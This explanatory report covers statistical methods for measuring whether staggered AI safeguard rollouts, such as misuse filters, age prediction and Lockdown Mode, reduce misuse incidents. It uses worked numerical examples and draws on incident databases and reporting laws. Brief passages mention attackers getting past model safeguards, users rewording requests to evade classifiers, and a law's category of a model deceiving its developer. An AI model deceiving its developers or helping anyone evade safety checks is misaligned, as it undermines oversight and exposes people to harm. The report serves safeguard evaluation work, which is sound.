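# Estimating Whether Staggered Safeguard Rollouts Reduce AI Misuse Incidents

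## What a safeguard rollout study has to estimate

Companies that run AI systems add safeguards, such as filters that block certain requests, age checks and limits on risky features, to prevent misuse. An example of misuse is someone asking a chatbot for help planning violence. A rollout study tests whether a safeguard prevents misuse once real people are using the product. It counts incidents, which are recorded misuse events that fit a definition fixed before the analysis. The count leaves out misuse that nobody detects or reports. The study is possible because a safeguard rarely reaches everyone on the same day.

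Laboratory tests measure how often determined attackers get past a model's safeguards. They don't show how often ordinary accounts cause incidents, or whether they do so less after a new filter arrives. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers who had ten tries still got past the defences of leading models about half the time, according to developers' own figures for models released up to July 2025. The report also describes important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in the real world, partly because models and products change too fast for anyone to collect systematic data.

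Recent rollouts have divided users by region, age and subscription tier. On 20 January 2026 OpenAI began using age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans. A model estimates from account behaviour whether a user is under 18, and if so, ChatGPT restricts content such as graphic violence and sexual role play. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) gives the European Union launch date only as "in the coming weeks", which is too vague for an analyst to use. Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that cuts off live web access and other routes by which an attacker could extract data, went to enterprise, education, healthcare and teacher plans on 13 February 2026. Personal and self-serve Business accounts got it from 4 June, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). Fortune (2025) reported on 29 October 2025 that Character.AI, a site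 where people talk to invented personas, would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. eSafety, the Australian online safety regulator, gives that date as the day the change took effect.

### One filter, four units

A hypothetical company offers two products, a chat app and an image tool, in two regions, north and south. It adds the same misuse filter to three of the four product-region combinations, each time on the first day of a month.

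| Unit | Adoption date | Months without the filter | Months with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app, north | 1 March | January–February | March–December |
| Image tool, north | 1 June | January–May | June–December |
| Image tool, south | 1 September | January–August | September–December |
| Chat app, south | never | January–December | none |

Each row is a unit that the study follows over time. A unit's adoption date is the day the filter starts to apply to it, and units that share a date form a cohort (here every cohort has a single member). A unit is "treated" from its adoption date on. The dates give the company three chances to compare a unit that has just received the filter with one that doesn't have it. The southern chat app matters most for the last of these comparisons. *Treatment Effects in Staggered Adoption Designs with Non-Parallel Trends* (2023) explains that once every unit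 is treated, no comparison group is left for the periods that follow.

A unit can also be a single account, and then the adoption date needs more care. Methods for staggered adoption usually assume that a treated unit stays treated, as *Comparative Evaluation of Difference in Differences Methods for Staggered Adoption Interventions* (2025) explains, but ChatGPT accounts do not always stay treated. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT for Teens* that OpenAI started moving the minors it could detect into a restricted version in August 2026. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an updated prediction can move an account into that version long after the account opened, and an adult who verifies their age is moved out again. With Lockdown Mode, the day OpenAI offers the setting is not the day a user turns it on, so the effect of offering it is separate from the effect of using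 it. Errors in these dates can also put accounts that already have the safeguard into the comparison group. According to *Staggered Adoption DiD Designs with Misclassification and Anticipation* (2025), this risk grows when groups adopt at different times.

### Why before and after is not enough

Suppose the northern chat app had 400 incidents in January and February, before the filter, and 648 from March to May, after it. Incidents rose from 200 a month to 216, but people were also using the app more. Exposure, the amount of use over which incidents could occur, went from 1,000,000 conversations in the first period to 1,800,000 in the second, so the rate fell from 40 incidents per 100,000 conversations to 36. The choice of exposure measure can change the answer. When Character.AI announced its ban, it also announced an interim limit of two hours of chat a day for minors. A limit like that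 could lower incidents per account without changing incidents per conversation.

A plain before-and-after comparison attributes the whole fall of 4 to the filter, including the effects of anything else that happened in March. Commercial chatbots change often. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company retired GPT-4o and several other models on 13 February 2026, the same day Lockdown Mode reached enterprise plans. On 22 January, two days after age prediction began, it changed the default personality of its GPT-5.2 Instant model. Either change could plausibly have altered how people used the product or how often the model complied with bad requests. Companies also tend to act just after a spike in incidents, when the count would probably have come down anyway.

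Difference-in-differences deals with shared changes by subtracting them. It takes the change in a unit that received the safeguard and removes the change, over the same months, in a unit that did not. In the southern chat app the company recorded 100 incidents in 500,000 conversations before March and 195 in 750,000 from March to May, which gives this table of incidents per 100,000 conversations:

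| | January–February | March–May | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app, north (filter from 1 March) | 40 | 36 | −4 |
| Chat app, south (no filter) | 20 | 26 | +6 |
| North minus south | 20 | 10 | −10 |

The southern figures suggest that misuse was growing, so that a small fall in the north hides a larger effect. The estimate is (36 − 40) − (26 − 20) = −10. Someone who looked only at March to May would have seen 36 against 26 and concluded that the filter made things worse, when the north simply had more misuse to begin with. (Four units are enough to show the arithmetic. They are far too few to tell an effect from chance.)

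The usual notation makes clear what the number −10 is an estimate of. Write Yₜ(g) for the incident rate a unit would have in period t if it adopted the filter at date g, and Yₜ(∞) for its rate in the same period if it never did. These are potential outcomes. For the northern chat app in March to May the company observes the outcome with the filter, 36. It can never observe the outcome without it. Difference-in-differences fills the gap with 40 + 6 = 46, the northern starting point plus the southern change, and compares 36 with that. The target is the effect on the treated:

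E[Yₜ(g) − Yₜ(∞) | G = g]

E means an average, and G is the date a unit actually adopted the filter. The quantity is the average difference the filter made, in period t, to the units that got it at date g. It does not measure what the filter would do in the south, where the users and their habits may differ.

### What the comparison takes for granted

The number 46 depends on the assumption of parallel trends, which means that without the filter, the northern rate would have changed as the southern rate did. The two rates can start at different levels. *Investigating Impacts of Health Policies Using Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2023), which studied antibiotic prescribing after the adoption of an online consultation system, uses a weaker version that requires parallel trends only among units with the same measured characteristics. Both versions concern a rate that nobody can observe,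 so data can make them more or less believable but cannot prove them.

The estimate also depends on the scale. The southern rate rose by 6 incidents per 100,000 conversations, or 30%. If the northern rate would have risen by the same amount without the filter, it would have reached 46, so the filter cut misuse by about 22%. If it would have risen by the same percentage, it would have reached 40 × 1.3 = 52, and the cut is about 31%. These assumptions can't both hold because the regions started from different levels. *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* (2021) advises researchers to justify parallel trends for the scale they use, unless the timing of treatment was close to random. A percentage scale often seems more natural for misuse counts, since growth in a product tends to multiply its problems, but that judgement requires knowledge of the product.

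The no-anticipation assumption is that a safeguard has no effect before its adoption date. Announcing a safeguard in advance can violate this assumption. In October 2025, Meta's *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025) described controls over teenagers' AI chats planned for early 2026. By April 2026, parents in the US, UK, Australia, Canada and Brazil could see the topics their teenagers had discussed with Meta's assistant, with other countries to follow within weeks, according to the company's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026). Teenagers who knew this was coming had months to change their habits or switch to another service.

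The direction of the error depends on how users respond to the warning. Suppose users of the northern chat app heard about the filter in January and rushed to misuse the app before it arrived, raising the rate for January and February from a normal 37 to 40. The right figure for March to May without the filter is then 37 + 6 = 43, and the true effect is −7, so the company's estimate of −10 overstates the reduction. If the worst users had left early instead, the estimate would have understated it. Some methods allow for a known period of anticipation and take their baseline from before it. This helps when the announcement has a date, but less when rumours spread beforehand. A divergence before adoption can also come from trends that were never parallel, so *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) analyses the two problems together.

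The remaining assumption is no interference between units, meaning that the filter in one unit does not change incidents in another. This is hard to believe for misuse, because a person whom the filter stops may go where there is none. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool* (2025) argues that teenagers will find "the weakest links" when chatbot companies protect them unevenly, though it offers no measurement. The same could happen between two regions of one product. If 30 of the 195 southern incidents from March to May came from northern users who had switched regions to escape the filter, the southern rate without them would have been 22, a rise of 2, and the northern effect would be −4 − 2 = −6.

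An effect of −6 incidents per 100,000 conversations means 108 fewer incidents over 1,800,000 northern conversations. Thirty of those reappeared in the south, so the company avoided 78 overall. The original estimate of −10 implied 180. Displacement inflated that figure because the moved incidents raised the rate in the south, which served as the comparison, and because the company counted them as prevented.

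### Following accounts until a first incident

A whole product has incidents every month, but most accounts never have one. When accounts are the units, it is therefore often more informative to measure how long each account went before its first incident. That time is unknown for accounts that close, or are still open when the study ends, without having had an incident. In the invented example below, the company follows ten accounts for up to six months from the day each one opens.

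| Account | Last month of follow-up | Why follow-up ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | first incident |
| 2 | 2 | first incident |
| 3 | 2 | user closed the account at the end of the month |
| 4 | 3 | first incident |
| 5 | 3 | first incident |
| 6 | 3 | user closed the account at the end of the month |
| 7 | 5 | first incident |
| 8 | 6 | study ended |
| 9 | 6 | study ended |
| 10 | 6 | study ended |

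Accounts 3, 6, 8, 9 and 10 are censored, meaning that follow-up stopped before the company saw an incident. *SurvITE* (2021) explains that a censored record still shows that the individual had no event up to the censoring time. Account 6, for example, went at least three months without an incident, and the analysis should use that fact without assuming whether an incident came later.

The risk set is the group of accounts still under observation and incident-free just before a given moment. The hazard is the rate at which accounts in that group have a first incident. Suppose ten accounts started, and by the start of month 3, accounts 1 and 2 had already had their first incident and account 3 had closed. That leaves a risk set of seven. Accounts 4 and 5 had a first incident during the month, so the monthly hazard is 2/7, or about 29%.

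Survival is the probability of going a given time without an incident, found by multiplying the monthly chances of avoiding one. Over six months these are 9/10, 8/9, 5/7, 4/4, 3/4 and 3/3, and their product is 3/7, about 43%. So an estimated 57% of such accounts would have an incident within six months if all stayed open. A simple count gives five in ten, which is too low because it includes the two closed accounts as if they had stayed open and incident-free for all six months. The negative logarithm of survival equals the hazard added up over time, and *Causal Duration Analysis with Diff-in-Diff* (2024) uses that identity to apply difference-in-differences to waiting times.

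The 57% figure is valid only if the accounts that closed would have gone on to misbehave at the same rate as those that stayed. If a filter annoys the people most inclined to misuse the product and they close their accounts, the remaining group will look better behaved than the original one, even if the filter never blocked a harmful request that mattered.

### Incidents, waiting times and shares

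A company might want to lower the number of incidents per unit of use, lengthen the time to a first incident, or reduce the share of accounts that ever have one. A safeguard can achieve one of these goals and miss another.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 accounts, 100 misuse the product over six months. Eighty do it once and 20 do it sixteen times each, which makes 400 incidents. If the company immediately bans every account at its first incident, the total falls to 100, and the rate per conversation falls by about three quarters if total use hardly changes. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) describes roughly this kind of policy for serious violations, with automated flags, human review and immediate loss of access for a bannable offence. Unless the threat of a ban deters some of them, the same 100 accounts still have a first incident at the same time as before. A study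 of time to first incident would therefore find no effect, even though the bans removed most of the harm.

A filter that stops the 80 casual users but doesn't hinder the 20 persistent ones has nearly the opposite effect. The share of accounts with an incident drops from 10% to 2%, while incidents fall only from 400 to 320. The better measure depends on the harm. For spam, the total probably matters most, but where a single success could be a disaster, the concern is whether the filter stops the 20 persistent users.

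Bans also complicate the count of units. OpenAI says that it may ban a user's other accounts and tries to stop new ones, but a user who gets back in under a new name appears in the data as a new account with a very short time to its first incident. Enforcing the rules can therefore raise the hazard among new accounts.

The share of accounts that ever have an incident also needs a stated period. If new accounts have to wait a month before they can use the image tool, their first incidents with that tool come a month later. Over a year, nearly as many accounts may have an incident as would have without the wait. In a six-month study, some of the delayed incidents happen after follow-up ends, so the measured share drops even though those incidents were only postponed.

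## What incident records can and cannot count

We took the incident counts in the northern chat app example as given. In practice, someone has to notice and record each incident, and the counts depend heavily on who does this.

| Source | Who records | What triggers a record | Delay | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Volunteers submit reports, editors accept them | An article, court filing or post about an alleged harm or near harm | Days to years | None |
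| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Language models sort news coverage | A cluster of articles about one event | Follows the press | None |
| Mandatory reports | The company | An event that meets a legal definition | A legal deadline, usually days after discovery | Rare |
| Company logs and bans | Classifiers, reviewers, users who complain | A flag, a complaint or a ban | Often immediate, longer with human review | Complete, but internal |
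| Company transparency figures | The company | A decision to publish | Months | Sometimes, as a share of users |

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that an event appears in a public database only if someone detects the harm, recognises that AI played a part, keeps a record and passes it to someone who will report it. The database must then pick up the report and judge it to be in scope. Misuse often drops out early, because attackers do not identify themselves and nobody reports failed attacks. The same researchers tried to work out whether cyberattacks and deepfake scams were becoming more or less harmful relative to exposure, but could not classify either.

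Press coverage also varies by place. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that databases based on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. A constant gap in coverage between two regions would barely distort a comparison of percentage changes, but the comparison would be distorted if the gap widened when a safeguard made the news in one region. Some harms are rarely recorded anywhere. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependency on a chatbot rarely produces a single reportable event.

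The totals in these databases have grown. Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, found about 20 incidents and hazards a month in the OECD monitor in 2018 and more than 500 by late 2023. More use of AI, more harm per use and more reporting could each produce this rise. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate use from harm for American users who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They estimated that conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. All conversations about suicide or self-harm rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to about 33%. Both estimates extend OpenAI's published figures to other companies' chatbots, and annual totals are too coarse to evaluate a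 safeguard whose rollout is staggered by month.

A company can count its own conversations and accounts, which solves most of the exposure problem, but its logs still miss some incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The study covered production incidents of all kinds, so the share for misuse may differ. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders cannot analyse records that developers keep to themselves. Published figures also often give percentages without the underlying counts.

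### Self-driving cars in two records

California requires every company that tests self-driving cars on its public roads to report each collision within ten days and its autonomous miles once a year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used those reports to check the AI Incident Database, which held 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. The paper reports 85 months of overlap between the two sources, but the dates it gives, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.

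The database never had more than 4 incidents in a month, while the official record had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Shifting the database counts by two months raised the correlation to 0.199, but no shift of up to six months made it statistically significant. A constant reporting delay therefore does not explain the mismatch.

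The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", applying the same rules to both records. The records agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of what was possible:

(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Part of the disagreement was unavoidable. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, while California had collisions in every month, so those months could never match. Even a fair random sample of one or two collisions a month would follow the full count only loosely. The database also includes incidents from outside California and some that were not collisions, such as allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software. The low figures show that the database's monthly counts can't substitute for collision counts, but they don't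 prove that the press distorts the trend in any particular direction.

The robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its mandatory collision reports fell from 6 to 8 a month to almost none. But the news-based record contained slightly more self-driving incidents in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, because coverage had surged. The increase was not statistically significant, but someone with only that record would have had no sign that the suspension reduced collisions.

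The raw number of database incidents was almost flat from December 2020 to November 2024, the period for which mileage was available. Incidents per million miles fell by an estimated 0.023 a month, or about 1.1 over the whole period, which is a large decline against an average of 1.67. The estimate is very uncertain (p = 0.274), and the mileage covers only California, while the incidents also come from elsewhere. Growth in driving may well have hidden an improvement in safety, as the researchers suggest, but these data cannot establish that.

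These are all accidents, while a rollout study is about misuse. But collisions should be easier to record than misuse. They leave damage and usually involve other people, and in California the company has to report them. Someone who uses a chatbot to write a fraudulent email has every reason to keep quiet, and the victim may never learn that a chatbot was involved. If news reports capture collisions this poorly, they are unlikely to capture hidden misuse any better.

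### When the safeguard changes the record

Suppose the filter cuts true misuse in the northern chat app by 30%, from 1,000 cases to 700. It also sends more suspicious conversations to reviewers, so the company now detects 40% of cases instead of 20%. Recorded incidents rise from 200 to 280, an increase of 40%, because the recorded count is the true count multiplied by the share detected:

0.7 × (0.40 / 0.20) = 1.4

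The filter would appear harmful if the detected share rose above about 28.6%. Subtracting the change in the south does not correct this, because detection improved only in the north. A study of time to first incident has the same problem, because better detection makes the first recorded incident come sooner.

The error can also make the safeguard look more effective than it is. If the company counts completed misuse with a classifier that recognises 400 of the 1,000 cases, and then installs the same classifier as its filter, the filter will block those 400 cases. Recorded misuse will fall to zero while the other 600 cases continue. If the company counted blocked requests as incidents, the count would stay at 400. The study's definition of an incident has to specify in advance whether blocked attempts are included.

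People's willingness to report can also change. In simulations, Cebrian and colleagues found that supervisors who prioritize certain reports may encourage more reports of that kind and discourage others. A company that adds a prominent "report" button along with its filter could see a similar shift in reporting.

### Measuring both periods the same way

The most direct remedy is to audit a random sample of conversations, whether or not the classifier flagged them. The company draws the same fraction from every unit and month, and reviewers apply the same written criteria throughout. With a million conversations in each period of the example, the company could confirm every flagged case and check a random 5% of the rest:

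| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed among flagged conversations | 200 | 280 |
| Found in the 5% sample of the rest | 40 | 21 |
| Scaled up by 20 | 800 | 420 |
| Estimated total | 1,000 | 700 |

The audit recovers the 30% fall, but this takes about 50,000 reviewed conversations in each period. Even then, the standard error of the difference is about 150 cases, so the estimated fall of 300 is only just distinguishable from sampling error. Misuse is so rare that small audits will find almost none. Reviewers must also recognise misuse, which is hard if a user spreads a harmful task over many innocent-looking conversations.

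A cheaper method is to freeze one version of a classifier and run it on both old and new logs. If it misses the same share of misuse in each period, the missed cases don't affect the percentage change. Mengesha and colleagues likewise note that stable biases in public data matter less for trends, as long as the measurement protocol stays fixed. False alarms, however, do distort the percentage change. Suppose a classifier finds half of all misuse and wrongly flags one conversation in a thousand. It might flag 500 real cases and 1,000 false alarms before the filter, then 350 real cases and 1,000 false alarms after it, which would make a 30% fall in misuse look like a 10% fall. Human review can remove the false alarms, but it can't correct for evasion. If users learn to reword their requests and the frozen classifier now finds only 35% of misuse, it will find 245 cases instead of 500, and the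 filter will seem to have cut misuse by half.

Outcomes that someone else records, such as fraud complaints or insurance claims, do not depend on the company's classifier. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers build a shared incident database from public and policyholder data. For harms too private or too common for incident reports, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and platform data. But outside outcomes dilute a safeguard's effect because they also include incidents that don't involve the app. If the northern app plays a part in 2% of fraud complaints, a 30% cut in its misuse lowers the total by just 0.6%. Few complaints will name the app, either.

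### What counts as one incident

Mengesha and colleagues suggest writing the outcome as a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts, and over what period. For the filter, the question could be "Among conversations in the northern chat app, how many produced usable instructions for violence each month?" That wording excludes blocked requests and sets the exposure measure.

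If one user obtains harmful instructions in five conversations on the same evening, the company could count one incident or five. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's open problems, along with how to count harm that one model spreads across many people. A study of total harm, unlike one of waiting times, needs to include the repeats. Its statistical model also has to allow for clustering, because incidents from one account tend to occur together.

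Multiple reports of the same event can also inflate incident counts. The 75 self-driving incidents in Abraham and colleagues' study had 565 reports between them. The OECD monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so a story that returns to the news weeks later can become a new incident. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they got 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained. In the AI Incident Database, by contrast, twelve matching entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, almost all from two entries that each described many conversations.

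Severity needs its own definition, because an existing severity label may measure something else. Abraham and colleagues weighted the self-driving incidents by a database field that reflected analysts' judgements about national security. It rated 72 of the 75 incidents as negligible or minor and none as severe, even though people had died in crashes in 2016 and 2018.

### Incidents that arrive late

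Each incident has a date when it happened and a date when someone recorded it. The average gap between them was 170 days for the self-driving incidents. For deepfake incidents since 2021, the median gap was one day and the mean was 17 days. If these delays differ between regions, a safeguard can appear to have an effect when it has none.

Suppose the north and the south each have 100 incidents a month, and the filter does nothing. Southern incidents enter the record at once, while northern ones take two months. An analyst downloads the data at the end of May and sorts the incidents by the date they happened. Northern incidents from April and May are still missing.

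| Recorded incidents per month | January–February | March–May | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (filter from 1 March) | 100 | 33 | −67 |
| South (no filter) | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The estimate for a useless filter is −67 incidents a month, an error that would disappear if the analyst waited until the end of July. Sorting incidents by report date instead avoids the missing months but makes the effect appear later than it occurred. If the filter had really halved northern misuse from 1 March, the reports that arrived in March and April would still have concerned January and February. The average for March to May would be 83, and the analyst would find an effect of −17 instead of −50.

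An analyst who cannot wait for late reports can scale up recent counts based on the usual reporting delay. Abraham and colleagues did this for deepfakes, multiplying the latest month's count by up to five. Each region needs its own correction, since a shared one would make the southern counts too high and leave the northern ones too low. The correction also assumes that the safeguard did not change the delay, which is doubtful if the filter sends cases straight to reviewers.

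### What the reporting laws will supply

Several governments now require AI companies to report serious incidents. The laws differ in detail, but they all cover events far rarer than ordinary misuse.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same group | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems; providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
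| Main trigger | A "critical safety incident" | California's definition | A "serious incident", such as a death or serious harm to health |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 2, 10 or 15 days for high-risk systems |
| Public information | Anonymised annual totals | Reports exempt from public-records law | No duty to publish reports |

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or injury, one from tampering with or stealing a model's weights and the other from developers losing control of a model. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a single incident of certain kinds that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Expert-level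 help with a biological weapon could qualify if the harm were large enough, but a chatbot helping one person plan a stabbing would not. The law also didn't cover a widely reported hacking incident involving OpenAI, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The reports contain little that a rollout study could use. California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the same four items for New York. Neither state's list includes the product, the region, the amount of use or the safeguards in place at the time.

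Outside researchers will see even less. California's codified statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law and requires anonymised, aggregated reports every year from 1 January 2027. CalMatters (2025) noted that anonymity will hide which models were involved. New York's reports are also exempt from its public-records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) proposes a secure channel between states, which would help regulators but not the public.

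The EU's definition of a serious incident has a lower threshold, which includes a single death, serious harm to one person's health or a breach of fundamental rights. It requires actual harm, so a near miss does not count. Mengesha and colleagues explain that reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities and those on general-purpose models go to the EU AI Office, and that no one is required to combine or publish them.

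These rules may still change. California released further steps on mandatory safety standards on 18 November 2026 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). New rules can also affect a company's own logs. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). A company that improves its monitoring to prepare for that date may log more misuse from then on, which would distort the estimated effect of a filter introduced in the same month.

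## Comparing incident rates when rollout dates differ

The hypothetical company activated its filter on three different dates, so it can compare its products in several ways, some of which are misleading. This table extends the example to the whole year. Rates are incidents per 100,000 conversations, and a dagger marks periods with the filter on.

| Unit | January–February | March–May | June–August | September–December |
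|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app, north | 40 | 36† | 33† | 34† |
| Image tool, north | 30 | 34 | 30† | 27† |
| Image tool, south | 12 | 14 | 15 | 12† |
| Chat app, south | 20 | 26 | 27 | 28 |

### One effect for each cohort and period

Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, start from a separate effect for every cohort in every period. They call it the group-time average treatment effect, or ATT(g, t). It is the effect on the treated defined earlier, calculated separately for each adoption date g and period t. To estimate it, the analyst takes each unit's change in rate from the last period before date g to period t. If Δ is that change, then

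ATT(g, t) = E[Δ | G = g] − E[Δ | G > t]

The condition G > t selects the units without the filter in period t, including those that never get it. Under parallel trends and no anticipation, subtracting these units' average change leaves the filter's effect.

For the northern chat app in March to May, the rate fell by 4 while the other three units rose by an average of 4, so the effect is −8. (The earlier figure of −10 came from the southern chat app alone.) In June the northern image tool gets the filter and leaves the comparison group. The northern chat app's change still runs from January–February, and the two southern units rose by an average of 5 over that time, so the effect is −7 − 5 = −12. The other estimates follow in the same way:

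| Cohort | March–May | June–August | September–December | Cohort average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March (chat app, north) | −8 | −12 | −14 | −11.3 |
| June (image tool, north) | | −5 | −9 | −7 |
| September (image tool, south) | | | −4 | −4 |

By the last period, only the southern chat app remains without the filter, so every estimate in that column depends on a single product. An analyst could use only never-treated units for comparison, which avoids products already reacting to a filter they expect soon. But products that never get a filter may differ a lot from those that do. Callaway and Sant'Anna also drop any unit treated from the first period, such as a product that launched with the filter, because it has no untreated rate to start from.

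The same subtraction works for periods before adoption, when the result should be zero. *Designing Difference in Difference Studies With Staggered Treatment Adoption* (Freedman, Hollingsworth and colleagues, 2023) recommends this as a partial test of the assumptions. The northern image tool passes because its incident rate rose by 4 between winter and spring, the same as the average rise for the two southern units. Over the same period, the southern image tool's rate rose by only 2, while the southern chat app's rose by 6. This gap is a reason to distrust the September estimate, although it may be due to chance because there is only one product on each side.

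### Averaging the effects

Six effects are easy to read, but monthly data would produce 21. One way to summarise the effects is to average them by time since adoption. The average is −5.7 in a cohort's first period with the filter, −10.5 in its second and −14 in its third. The filter may work better with age, but part of this growth comes from the changing mix of cohorts. All three cohorts contribute to the first average, but only the March cohort, which had the largest effect from the start, contributes to the third.

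Callaway and Sant'Anna constructed an example in which the effect shrinks over time in all three cohorts, but the average effect appears to grow because the cohorts with the longest follow-up also have the largest effects. They avoid this by averaging over the same cohorts at every point. With only the March and June cohorts, the filter's effect goes from −6.5 to −10.5, and the third period drops out because the June cohort has no data for it.

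Averaging within each cohort first gives −11.3, −7 and −4, and the average of those is −7.4. A plain average of all six effects is −8.7, because three of them come from the March cohort. Callaway and Sant'Anna prefer to average by cohort when the units that benefit most adopt first, which would happen if a company gave its filter to the worst-affected product first. Larger cohorts usually get more weight. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), which studied open-source projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor at different times, weighted each cohort by its number of projects. A company that wants to know how many incidents it prevented should weight by conversations instead.

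A filter may have a larger effect in one cohort because that product's users differ, not because the filter suits the product better. *Group-Level Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Difference-in-Differences* (Bearth, van 't Hoff and Johansen, 2026) presents a method that compares effects between subgroups after giving them the same mix of chosen characteristics.

### How the older regression can mislead

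Analysts used to handle staggered dates with a single regression, called two-way fixed effects:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + βDᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

αᵢ is a constant for each unit, γₜ is a constant for each period, Dᵢₜ is 1 when unit i has the safeguard in period t and 0 otherwise, and the last term is random error. With two units and two periods, β equals the difference-in-differences estimate. Many researchers assumed that with more units and rollout dates, β would be some sensible average.

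Suppose two products would each have an incident rate of 100 in every period without a safeguard. One gets the safeguard in period 2 and the other in period 3.

| Product | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Late | 100 | 100 | 90 |

The safeguard lowers incidents by 10 and then 30 in the early product and by 10 in the late one. These three effects average −16.7, but the regression estimate is β = 0.

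Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing*, explains how this happens. The regression estimate is a weighted average of every comparison between two groups over two periods, and some of those comparisons use units that already have the treatment. Here there are two. Between periods 1 and 2, the early product changes by −10 and the late product by 0, which gives −10. Between periods 2 and 3, the late product gets the safeguard, and the regression compares it with the early one:

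(90 − 100) − (70 − 90) = +10

The early product fell by 20 because its safeguard was becoming more effective. The regression treats that fall as a background trend, so the late product seems to have done worse than expected. The two comparisons have equal weight and cancel out.

Gardner, Thakral and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Stage Differences in Differences*, give a formula for the weight that each group-time effect receives. In this example the weights are 1 for the early product in period 2, −½ for the early product in period 3 and ½ for the late product. The largest reduction therefore counts against the safeguard:

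1 × (−10) − ½ × (−30) + ½ × (−10) = 0

Adding a third product that stays at 100 and never gets the safeguard changes the weights to ½, 0 and ½. The estimate becomes −10, which at least has the right sign, but the 30-point reduction has zero weight, so it does not affect the estimate.

The regression can also overstate a filter's effect. Suppose users learn to evade the filter, and its effect shrinks from −20 in the first period after rollout to −10 in the second. Incidents over the three periods are then 100, 80 and 90 for the early product and 100, 100 and 80 for the late one. The regression estimates an effect of −25, a larger reduction than the filter achieved in any period. Such evasion is plausible for many misuse filters, and it would lead the older method to overstate how well they work.

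The regression works if effects are constant over time and across units, and Freedman and colleagues consider it convenient when effects vary only a little. The problem also occurs with real data. In Callaway and Sant'Anna's study of minimum wages and teenage employment in the United States from 2001 to 2007, their method and the older regression gave qualitatively different results.

### Repairs and their assumptions

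The main corrections exclude units that already have the safeguard from the comparison group. In the two-product example, they recover only the early product's effect of −10 in period 2. They can't estimate any effect for period 3, because both products have the safeguard by then.

Imputation fits the unit and period constants, αᵢ and γₜ, using only observations without the safeguard. It then predicts what each treated unit's rate would have been without the safeguard and subtracts the prediction from the actual rate. In the four-unit example, the predicted rates for the northern chat app are 44, 45 and 46.7, so the effects are −8, −12 and −12.7. The not-yet-treated comparison gave −14 for the last effect because it measured the southern chat app's rise from January–February alone. Imputation estimates that app's normal level from all its earlier periods, and its January–February rate was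 unusually low relative to that level.

The two-stage method of Gardner and colleagues gives the same point estimates as imputation but calculates the standard errors differently. It subtracts the unit and period constants from every observation, then regresses what is left on whether the unit has the safeguard.

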